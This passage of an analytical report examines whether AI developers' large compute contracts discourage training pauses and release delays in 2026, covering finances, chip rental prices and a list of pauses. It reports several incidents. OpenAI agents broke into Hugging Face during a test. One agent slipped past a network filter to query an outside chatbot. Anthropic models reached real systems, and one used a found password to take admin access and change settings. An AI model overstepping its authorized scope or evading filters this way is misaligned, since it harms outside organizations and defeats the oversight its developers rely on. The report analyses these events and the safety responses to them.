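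Anthropic's deals range from plans to near-firm obligations. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, described a draft with more than $600 billion in commitments and negotiations that could add another $150 billion. The public filing later estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for future TPUs, probably the same capacity that was under negotiation. Payment for those chips still depends on the suppliers making them available and on other conditions. The Lambda contract is closer to a firm obligation, but most of it lapses if Lambda can't get its building. Anthropic pays Nscale only as Nscale delivers capacity that Anthropic accepts.

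Even with firm contracts, Anthropic may not get all the computing capacity it has ordered, because some of its suppliers need outside financing to buy chips. It warned that "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered," as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. A shortfall would reduce what Anthropic has to pay, but only by leaving it without the chips. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* also says actual spending may be lower because some agreements are conditional.

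### The companies and lenders behind the compute

Anthropic's payments support other companies' debts. In October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. UA.News, citing Fortune, reports that if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders sell the equipment, and Broadcom pays the difference if the sale brings in less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt.

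Broadcom has guaranteed 72.5 percent of the debt. If $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $18 billion, Broadcom pays the $11 billion difference between the sale price and the $29 billion it guaranteed. The lenders lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom's largest possible payment is about $43 billion.

The guarantee gives Broadcom a strong interest in Anthropic's solvency. Broadcom's risk also depends on what another user would pay for the chips. Andrew Giudici of the credit rating agency KBRA considers TPUs riskier to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Nvidia supports some of its customers in a similar way, as with the Ohio lease. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, warned that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

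Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell its products. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Their cloud businesses and Microsoft's brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and all three companies keep a share of those sales.

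A pause would affect these interests differently. Amazon's minimum averages about $11 billion a year, and a training pause would not reduce it. As long as Anthropic can pay, Amazon would lose only the spending above the minimum. But if Anthropic delays a release, Amazon may lose commissions on sales of the new model, and its shares in Anthropic may fall in value. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop rival models, so the delay might benefit other parts of their businesses.

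UA.News reports that Google and AMD tie part of the money they provide to Anthropic to lease obligations or to putting their equipment into operation. Anthropic could therefore lose funding as well as compute if it postponed new data centers. Pausing training without delaying construction would not have this effect.

Money from shareholders comes without these conditions. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its underwriters had bought all the additional shares they could, at $83 each. The share counts in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* put the company's total proceeds from the public offering at about $91.6 billion before fees, including $79.4 billion from the original shares.

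A company that owns computing capacity may have borrowed or leased to get it. Anthropic's SpaceXAI contract gives it the use of Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns, but *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* also reports that SpaceX has agreed to lease $40 billion of AI chips and servers from the investment firm Apollo. Anthropic can stop paying SpaceX 90 days after giving notice, which moves the risk of idle chips to SpaceX, because SpaceX would still have its own lease payments to make.

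*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. Once Meta has spent that money on data centers, it can't get the full amount back. But shareholders have no right to a monthly payment, so Meta could leave equipment bought with their money idle without defaulting. The sale would still dilute existing shareholders, who may want to see a return.

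AI companies also commit money to power. Observer, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators in September. Reuters could not independently confirm the report. Anthropic has also promised to bring new electricity generation online and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers. A company that paused would save on fuel but would not recover what it had already spent on generators and power lines.

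Some utilities also charge large customers for a minimum share of the power they reserve, even if they use less. A data center's operator therefore can't avoid part of its electricity bill. The charge protects other customers from paying for lines built for a data center that sits idle. The rules remain unsettled in much of the United States. In June 2026, the federal energy regulator ordered six grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users.

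### Revenue from recent models

The contracts run for years, but models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's report on the prospectus. This seems to strongly support the argument that Anthropic can't afford to delay a release.

The 80 percent figure also reflects customers moving from one Claude model to the next. Suppose a customer spends $100 a month and always uses the latest model. If Anthropic releases a new one every five months, all of this customer's spending comes from models under six months old, even if it never increases. If Anthropic then releases nothing for seven months, the share from new models falls to zero, but the customer may go on paying $100. The figure therefore measures how quickly customers switch, not how much they would spend if they had to wait for a new model.

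Customers' freedom to leave makes a long delay riskier. Observer reports that usage-based sales made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Muppidi and Hirsch found that five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in that period. If one or two of these customers moved most of their work to a rival, Anthropic could quickly lose several percent of its revenue.

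Epoch AI, a research institute cited by Yeni Şafak, estimates that freely downloadable models trail the leading paid ones by only about four months. If the developers of the downloadable models kept up that pace, delaying a release by six weeks would use up about a third of that lead. Prices are also falling. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September, after OpenAI made a much larger cut in July.

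Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of how its revenue changes when its models fall behind competitors'. Revenue grew by 47 percent from the previous quarter, compared with about 145 percent in the second. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to Anthropic's models comparing less well with those of OpenAI and others. Hindustan Times also cites large technology companies moving staff to their own tools and businesses limiting their AI spending, so weaker models are probably only part of the explanation. Revenue still grew quickly, which suggests that a few disappointing months need not leave Anthropic unable to pay its suppliers.

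The danger grows with time because Anthropic has committed to spend more than its current revenue would cover. The Business Times reports that its annualized revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, less than the estimated $103 billion a year that its five largest compute deals cost. Understanding AI concludes that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its compute spending. At the current pace of releases, that growth would have to come largely from models Anthropic has not yet trained.

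Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted by Yeni Şafak, that its precautions may let less constrained rivals improve their models faster. That risk would be smaller if all the leading developers delayed together.

### From a contract to a decision

The filings can show that Anthropic would owe money during a pause, but they can't show how executives weigh those payments when deciding whether to pause. An executive who follows the textbook rule and ignores unavoidable payments would sign the same contract as one who lets them affect the decision. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it divides compute between training, research and customers, so outsiders can't work out which capacity a given pause would free.

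The warnings in a prospectus are limited evidence of how managers think, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Muppidi and Hirsch counted 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. A warning that safety work might slow growth doesn't show that anyone cut that work short to protect growth. Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training a new model over security concerns, but only its internal documents could show how its contracts affected that delay.

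## Other uses for the capacity when frontier training stops

Anthropic's accounts at least set an upper limit on how much of its compute goes to frontier training. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware took the cost of serving paying customers from the prospectus and estimated the other two amounts.

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
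|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | At most 27% |
| Free access to Claude (estimate) | At most $119 million | At most $640 million | At most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |

The bottom row includes smaller research projects and the staff's own use of Claude as well as frontier training, so a training pause would free less than that row's compute, and possibly much less.

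Customers would probably use much of the freed capacity. Anthropic states in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute." A company selling shares has an incentive to say demand exceeds supply, but Anthropic's customers had noticed the shortage too. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic's service for software developers worked 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to April 8, which means it was down for almost 23 hours. Some business customers left because of the outages.

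The extra capacity could easily pay for itself. Each dollar Anthropic spent serving customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue, or $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. Additional chips would earn less than this average, but would cover their cost even if they earned only a fifth as much.

How quickly customers could use the extra capacity depends heavily on how much the company moves. If Anthropic gave customers another tenth of its compute, their capacity would rise by about 30 percent, and revenue grew by more than that even in the slow third quarter. If it gave them everything in the bottom row, their capacity would almost triple, and revenue would take more than eight months to grow that much at the third quarter's pace. Customers' use of compute might take longer, because spending on serving them rose only 2.3-fold in a year when revenue rose 14-fold, although the shortage held that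 spending down.

Demand also varies through the day. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes limits that Anthropic introduced for the hours between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when Europeans and Americans are both at work. Freed chips would be most useful in those six hours and might sit mostly idle overnight.

### What limits a move

In a large training run, all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next, so the slowest chips limit the speed of the whole run. Most customer requests don't depend on one another, so chips of different types or in different locations can handle them.

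Two listings from the Chinese market had very different hardware requirements. In Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium*, a company that wanted to train a model with 300 billion parameters asked for 16 matching servers, each with eight H200 chips, fast links between the chips and eight 400-gigabit network cards. In its *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, a renter wanted 16 H100 servers for three months but would accept any location, or ten H200 servers instead. The H200 has more memory, so ten H200 servers hold slightly more in total than 16 H100 servers. That flexibility suits inference, where memory often limits how many requests a chip can handle at once.

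Different makes of chip also need different software. According to UA.News, Anthropic built its own system for spreading work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. The system helps Anthropic move work within the company, but an outside tenant may have no software for Google's TPUs. Contracts can also limit reuse if a supplier forbids resale or a customer's data has to stay in a particular country.

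Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can stop a run and load a finished model onto the same chips, probably within days. Renting the chips to another company requires agreeing on terms and connecting the tenant's systems, which could take longer than a short pause.

### Experiments and safety research

A developer may prefer to keep the capacity for its own research. Smaller experiments can run at short notice when demand is low, but some would partly undo the pause. An experiment that finds a more efficient training method brings the next frontier model closer, even if nobody trains that model during the pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if this fails. A company with that plan may give freed chips to research before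 it gives them to customers.

Safety research could use some of the capacity, but probably not most of it at first. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave safety research 6 percent of its AI research compute, so doubling that share would use only another 6 percent. Safety research would have to grow to almost 17 times its size to use all of Anthropic's AI research compute, and researchers would need time to design that many useful projects.

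### SpaceXAI as a landlord

SpaceXAI rented out its own clusters while still trying to build frontier models. Its first large data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips from three generations. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an estimate by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities that SpaceXAI got only 11 percent of the chips' theoretical computing power, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google.

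SpaceX had also planned to train its models across Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than ten miles away. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that slow connections and an aging network hindered this plan. According to *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a fuller Chinese account of the same report, the company decided that renting out the site was worth more than fixing it. It moved its main training work to Colossus 2, whose chips are all the same generation, and rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

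Constantin puts Anthropic's rent at $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, while Mirae had estimated that the site could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Either the payment covers more than those chips or Anthropic paid well above the usual rates. Google agreed to pay SpaceX another $920 million a month from October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX now gets more than half its revenue from renting compute to the two companies.

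IBTimes UK, citing The New York Times, reports that Elon Musk threatened to dismiss employees who wasted chips and insisted that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark results. In August he temporarily renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete." So SpaceX was under pressure to use its expensive capacity, but that pressure favored renting the chips out over training on them.

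None of this restrained frontier development. SpaceX kept training its own models at Colossus 2, and Anthropic, a stronger competitor, got chips that had done little for SpaceX. Anthropic said it would use them mainly to relieve shortages for paying customers, but it runs all its compute as one pool, so new chips for customers can free other chips for training.

A developer that paused training for safety and rented its cluster to a rival could help the rival's models improve faster. It could require the rival to use the chips only for inference, but the rival could then switch its other chips from inference to training. Renting to companies that don't build frontier models would avoid most of this problem, though the rent might be lower.

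### Rental prices from 2024 to 2026

Several companies track the hourly price of renting a chip, but they use different mixes of contracts and sellers, so prices are comparable only within one series. For the third quarter of 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the H100 at $4.44 an hour, while the Silicon Data index cited in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) was $3.06 that September.

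| Chip | Series | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | SemiAnalysis | $5.78, first quarter of 2024 | $2.82, March 2026 | −51% |
| H100 | Silicon Data | $3.06, September 2024 | $2.36, June 2025 | −23% |
| B200 | Ornn | $2.31, early March 2026 | $4.95, late April 2026 | +114% |
| H100 | Ornn | January 2026 | October 2026 | +35% |
| B200 | Ornn | January 2026 | October 2026 | +120% |
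| H200 | Ornn | January 2026 | October 2026 | +160% |

The spring prices for the B200, a newer chip, come from Tunguz. The changes up to October come from Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which reports the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's analysis of Ornn's data.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that demand for H100s held firm or grew as more people ran freely downloadable models and inference expanded. Until late 2025, most of the industry had expected the H100 to keep getting cheaper because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips did the same work at lower cost.

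Reports show GPU rental prices rising during 2026 but differ on how much. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) draws on the same Andreessen Horowitz analysis and gives increases of 54 percent for the H100, 111 percent for the B200 and 143 percent for the H200. It also reports that H100 and B200 prices first fell about 23 percent below their January levels. Digital Citizen reports a smaller increase for the B200, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80.

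How much a company that pauses can recover by renting out its chips depends heavily on when it signed for them and when it rents them out. By SemiAnalysis's figures, a company that had agreed to pay the early 2024 price for an H100 and rented the chip out in March 2026 would have recovered about half of its payment. One that had signed in January 2026 and rented the chip out in October would probably have made a profit.

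### How far prices could fall before chips go idle

Vladimir Nesov, who has written about the economics of AI data centers, argues that a slowdown would make computing cheap long before it left many chips unused. He estimates that a data center's lifetime cost is only 10 to 20 percent more than the initial investment.

Suppose a data center costs $100 million to build and another $10 million to $20 million to run over its life. Leaving aside interest and profit, its owner needs $110 million to $120 million from customers to break even. Once the data center is built, though, running it beats shutting it down as long as customers pay more than the $10 million to $20 million it costs to run, which is 9 to 17 percent of the break-even amount. Nesov's estimate is somewhat higher, with data centers starting to go idle when prices fall to perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the level that would repay the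 investment.

Owners might instead switch the chips off until conditions improve. Nesov thinks this would rarely be profitable, because he expects an hour on today's chips to be worth five to ten times less in several years.

His estimate of running costs looks reasonable for electricity. Powering an H100 costs about 9 cents an hour before cooling, or 3 percent of SemiAnalysis's March 2026 price. The price needed to repay the investment varies by operator. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* suggests that the largest cloud companies' costs, including the cost of capital, could be 30 to 50 percent lower than a medium-sized company's. Smaller operators with expensive power would probably shut down first.

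The evidence on how quickly chips lose value is mixed. If the H100's price kept falling as fast as it did in SemiAnalysis's series between early 2024 and March 2026, it would drop to about a sixth of its starting price in five years, which is within Nesov's range. But Barkr, which tracks second-hand chip prices, found that the same models sold for 18 percent more in March 2026 than in July 2024. Both figures come from a period of heavy investment. In a slowdown, weak demand would push prices down, but chipmakers might develop new chips more slowly, which would help old ones keep their value.

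Critics also replied to Nesov that negotiating leases, going through bankruptcy and finding users for specialized hardware all take time, so chips could stand idle for months even when someone could run them at a profit. If rents stayed at 20 to 30 percent of the break-even price, nobody would have much reason to replace chips as they wore out, and the glut would eventually shrink.

Nesov's argument covers only whether the chips stay in use. Their owner may still go bankrupt, and lenders or a new owner could then run the same machines without having to earn back the original price. That would make both training and inference cheaper. If most developers agreed to stop training, a developer that refused could rent a large cluster for much less than it costs today.

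### Slowing down alone and together

A developer that paused frontier training alone in the autumn of 2026 should have had little trouble finding other users for Nvidia chips. Shanghai Metals Market reports that one renter offered 100,000 yuan a month for each server of H100s, well above the usual price, but found none available. In November, according to IBTimes UK, Musk said that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts of capacity from SpaceX, more than 30 times the size of Colossus 1. Musk was speaking as the supplier about possible demand, not about a signed contract.

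A joint slowdown would free far more capacity. Suppose all the leading developers divided their compute as Anthropic does, and used everything except the share for free access to serve paying customers or rent to others. The capacity available to customers would almost triple. If customers' total spending stayed the same, the price of an hour of compute would fall to about a third. By Nesov's estimate, chips that had been earning just enough to repay their cost would stay in use. However, a developer with a fixed-price contract would recover only a third of its payment. This calculation probably overstates the fall in U, the value of other work in the cost-of-delay formula, because a pause in frontier training alone would free less capacity and many customers are already waiting for more.

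Holding back new models at the same time could reduce U further. Tunguz observed that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in the price of B200s. The releases may not have caused all of those jumps, but customers would have less reason to rent extra chips if no better models were coming out.

Using the freed capacity to serve customers also creates pressure to deploy models more widely. A company with more compute to sell has reason to loosen usage limits, cut prices and promote its models for new kinds of work. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it ended peak-hour limits for some subscribers and sharply raised the limits for software developers. Wider deployment does little harm if existing models are safe enough. But if a company pauses training because it has found a fault that its released models share, deploying those models more widely spreads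 the fault to more users and tasks.

The extra capacity can also make delaying a release more expensive. If a company stops training while a finished model waits for safety tests, the freed chips have to serve an older model that earns less. The more chips the pause frees, the more revenue the company gives up each week it holds the new model back.

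## Training pauses and release delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training and held back some models in 2026, although both had committed to pay for large amounts of compute. The table lists the main decisions the two companies made themselves.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | General release | February to June |
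| Anthropic narrows its testing and training | Models reached real outside systems during tests | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned run | Not enough evidence that its models were aligned | The start of the run | Until August 28 |
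| OpenAI stops work on its most capable models | An agent got around a network filter | Training, testing and inference with tools | 11 days, from September 20 to October 1 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | The release planned for October | Open-ended |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | A higher standard for security and alignment | The start of the next frontier run | At least six weeks, from November to January |
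| Anthropic holds new frontier models | Misuse filters that need improvement | General release | Until the filters improve |

### OpenAI's stops in August and September

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for another ten days after the announcement, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

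The two-week pause did not cover pretraining or service to customers, so OpenAI still had work for its chips. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed the launch of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI warned of this risk on August 7 and began offering Astra to selected customers on September 3, less than four weeks later.

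The September stop was broader. OpenAI ended one training run and paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools, such as a web browser. According to the Press Trust of India, it did so after an agent in that run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press instead linked the stop to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI's leaders said the stop came "at a real competitive cost."

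Companies kept releasing new products. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to AI regulation, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the stop began, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later.

OpenAI gave up more revenue, at least for a time, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported the decision on September 28, citing The Wall Street Journal. Development doesn't seem to have stopped for long, because about a month later Mowshowitz was expecting version 6.2.

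METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own reports on the July attack, so there is good evidence for the event that led to the August pause. The dates of the pauses, however, come from OpenAI, which also decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

OpenAI also continuously uses compute to monitor its agents' actions with other software. This monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. If it covered a quarter of OpenAI's compute, it would take up another 5 percent of the total all year round, while stopping everything for 11 days would lose 3 percent of one year's computing time.

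On that assumption, monitoring uses more compute than the September stop did. But it keeps chips in use, so it costs a company little unless chips are scarce.

### Models that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, notes that Anthropic had never publicly said this of a model before, and suggests that the decision could benefit Anthropic commercially in the long run. An unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

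In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. This is the largest sacrifice either company has described. His estimate is plausible, since four months is longer than most leads in the industry.

Safety may not have been the only reason, though. That April, Anthropic was so short of compute that outages were driving away business customers, and it would have struggled to serve a popular new model to everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that are not obvious.

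Anthropic also had an accident during the summer. According to *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, an error during cybersecurity tests left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models got into real computer systems. One found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system, and changed settings there. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments. In a post at the end of August, it gave the length of the pause as several weeks.

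This pause was narrow and probably freed few chips. It also stopped some of the tests that measure how dangerous a model is, so Anthropic reduced one risk but had less information about others.

A company can keep using a model that it withholds from customers. In a risk report that Axios covered in August, Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that it had no current plans to release. The company was less confident in its assessment of this model than in its earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it didn't commit to pausing internally as well. A strong model restricted to staff can still occupy many chips, and if it speeds up research, the next frontier model may arrive sooner.

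*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days later. On November 9, it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, restricting Mythos to approved organizations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told CNBC, as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

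By November 30, Anthropic had put new general releases of frontier models on hold until it could improve its classifiers, the programs that detect attempted misuse. It had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so the hold had probably cost it little by then. If work on the classifiers takes months, the cost will be much higher.

### The training run that moved to January

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the year's longest training delay on November 30. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it judged that the next generation needed better alignment and better security around the model's weights than it could then provide. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, said that no particular security incident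 or concern prompted the decision and that Amodei would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

Smaller-scale research continued. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security and related projects, and is moving more than 100 others. The second group is about 2 percent of the roughly 5,300 people who worked there in September. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and it has built tightly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models.

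Investors had already heard about a delay. In the prospectus it filed on October 26, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. The two accounts probably describe the same decision, but they differ in emphasis:

| | Prospectus, October 26 | Essay, November 30 |
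|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks, with a possible extension |
| Reason | Protecting model weights and intellectual property from theft | Protecting model weights and improving alignment |
| Context | A risk to growth and competitiveness | An example of restraint for the industry |

The lengths are compatible, since a move from November to January could mean anything up to 13 weeks. The difference in reasons matters more. A company has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights, because a thief could copy a model that was very expensive to develop. If theft was the main concern, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic will give up money to protect the public, although a stolen model could also do a lot of harm.

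The prospectus came out before training was due to start in November, so there was no run to interrupt, although NDTV's report says Anthropic paused training. Anthropic had weeks to find other work for the chips, which makes a postponement cheaper than a sudden stop.

In the essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some readers doubted that Anthropic had paused at all. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent this time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception, and a third pointed to the staff transfers as a sign that the company was giving something up.

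Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the run begins. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has begun working with embedded outside evaluators, who are supposed to get access similar to an employee's. They could compare the old training schedule with records of chip use in November and December, which would largely establish whether Anthropic delayed the run.

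Even a real six-week delay may do little to slow Anthropic over a full year. METR, which spent August 12 to October 29 inside the company, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the central estimate is right and Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

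### The 14-day wait

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the rule experimental and a small first step toward a speed limit (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next one.

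The rule exempts safety, security and alignment research, and it does not require Anthropic to leave chips idle. Capability researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the additional progress they would have made with the new one. If the new model would make their work 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait loses about three days of progress and a 90-day wait loses 18. These losses would grow if models did most of the research themselves.

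Compute commitments give a company almost no reason to resist a rule requiring a longer wait, because its payments and its use of the chips stay much the same. Competition with rivals is a stronger reason to resist, which is presumably why Amodei wants the longer wait to apply to everyone.

Enforcement is the weak point, because Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches complains that the essay doesn't promise a published log of which jobs used a new model, or say that anyone will check compliance with the 14-day period.

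### The pledge Anthropic removed in February

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised that the company would stop training a model that reached a certain level of ability unless it could be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this promise with more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

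The first of Anthropic's two main reasons for the change was competition. The company argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Both quotations appear in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

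The second reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this incentive existed because a declaration could trigger very expensive precautions or a pause. Large payments for compute could strengthen the incentive by making a pause more expensive. Removing the pledge was one way to deal with the problem, but Anthropic could instead have had an outside body decide when a model reached the threshold.

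Neither reason mentions data centers or contracts. The pledge disappeared while Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were growing, nearly fivefold in the first half of 2026, and a company about to sign such contracts might well prefer not to have promised to stop. But this shows only that the two changes happened at about the same time, and competition alone would explain why the pledge was dropped.

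The later delay went further than the new policy seems to require. Amodei described leads of only a few months when he announced it, yet Anthropic postponed the run. The old pledge would have given outsiders a standard for judging whether six weeks was enough, but now the company decides what it needs to see by January.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

There is less evidence of restraint at the other large developers. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 with restricted access, and about four weeks later Mowshowitz described it as still in an evaluation period. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, by Freedom Bunker's count. United Daily News reported that Google had earlier shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, but companies also drop models because a better one is nearly ready, so a canceled release counts as restraint only if there is evidence of a safety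 reason.

In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. This explanation depends on his word, and it supported his argument at the time that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown. Poor performance can also delay a model, and executives would rather call a model unsafe than weak. Test results from before the delay, or an account from an outside evaluator, could show whether safety or performance was the reason. Without them, the safety explanation is possible but unproven, and the delay is weak evidence of how Meta weighs safety against its spending on compute.

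Elon Musk responded to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right." The best-documented setback at Musk's company, SpaceXAI, was technical trouble at Colossus 1, not a safety pause.

### Delays that companies did not choose

OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the US government's request, so it isn't evidence of what the company would do voluntarily. Anthropic's Fable was also suspended for part of that month. On the seventh day of the suspension, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that the chance of it ending by July 1 was slightly below 50%. The dispute was over filters meant to block offensive hacking while allowing defensive work, which he thought impossible without removing much of Fable's ability to write code. Unless Anthropic chose the suspension freely, it isn't evidence of what Anthropic would do voluntarily either.

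A pause ordered by an outside party can cost a company more than a voluntary pause of the same length, because the company has little time to plan other work for its chips.

### Whether commitments shortened the pauses

Companies with enormous compute bills can still pause. Anthropic postponed its most important training run while it had about $900 billion in commitments, and OpenAI stopped most work on its best models for 11 days.

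It is much harder to tell whether the pauses would have been longer without those bills. All the training stops were short, and the companies themselves decided when to resume. Customers could buy existing models throughout, and both companies launched new ones in the autumn. The longest restriction, on Mythos, affected a release but not training. One would expect roughly this from companies that want to keep their compute earning money, but also from companies that fear their rivals, or that fixed the problem in a few weeks and had no reason to wait longer.

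OpenAI's leaders spoke of competitive harm, Amodei spoke of a lost lead, and Anthropic warned investors about revenue and rivals. None of them described idle data centers as the problem. This is weak evidence against the claim that sunk compute spending pushes companies to keep training and deploying models, because an executive who wants praise for restraint would rather talk about giving up a lead than about paying for unused chips.

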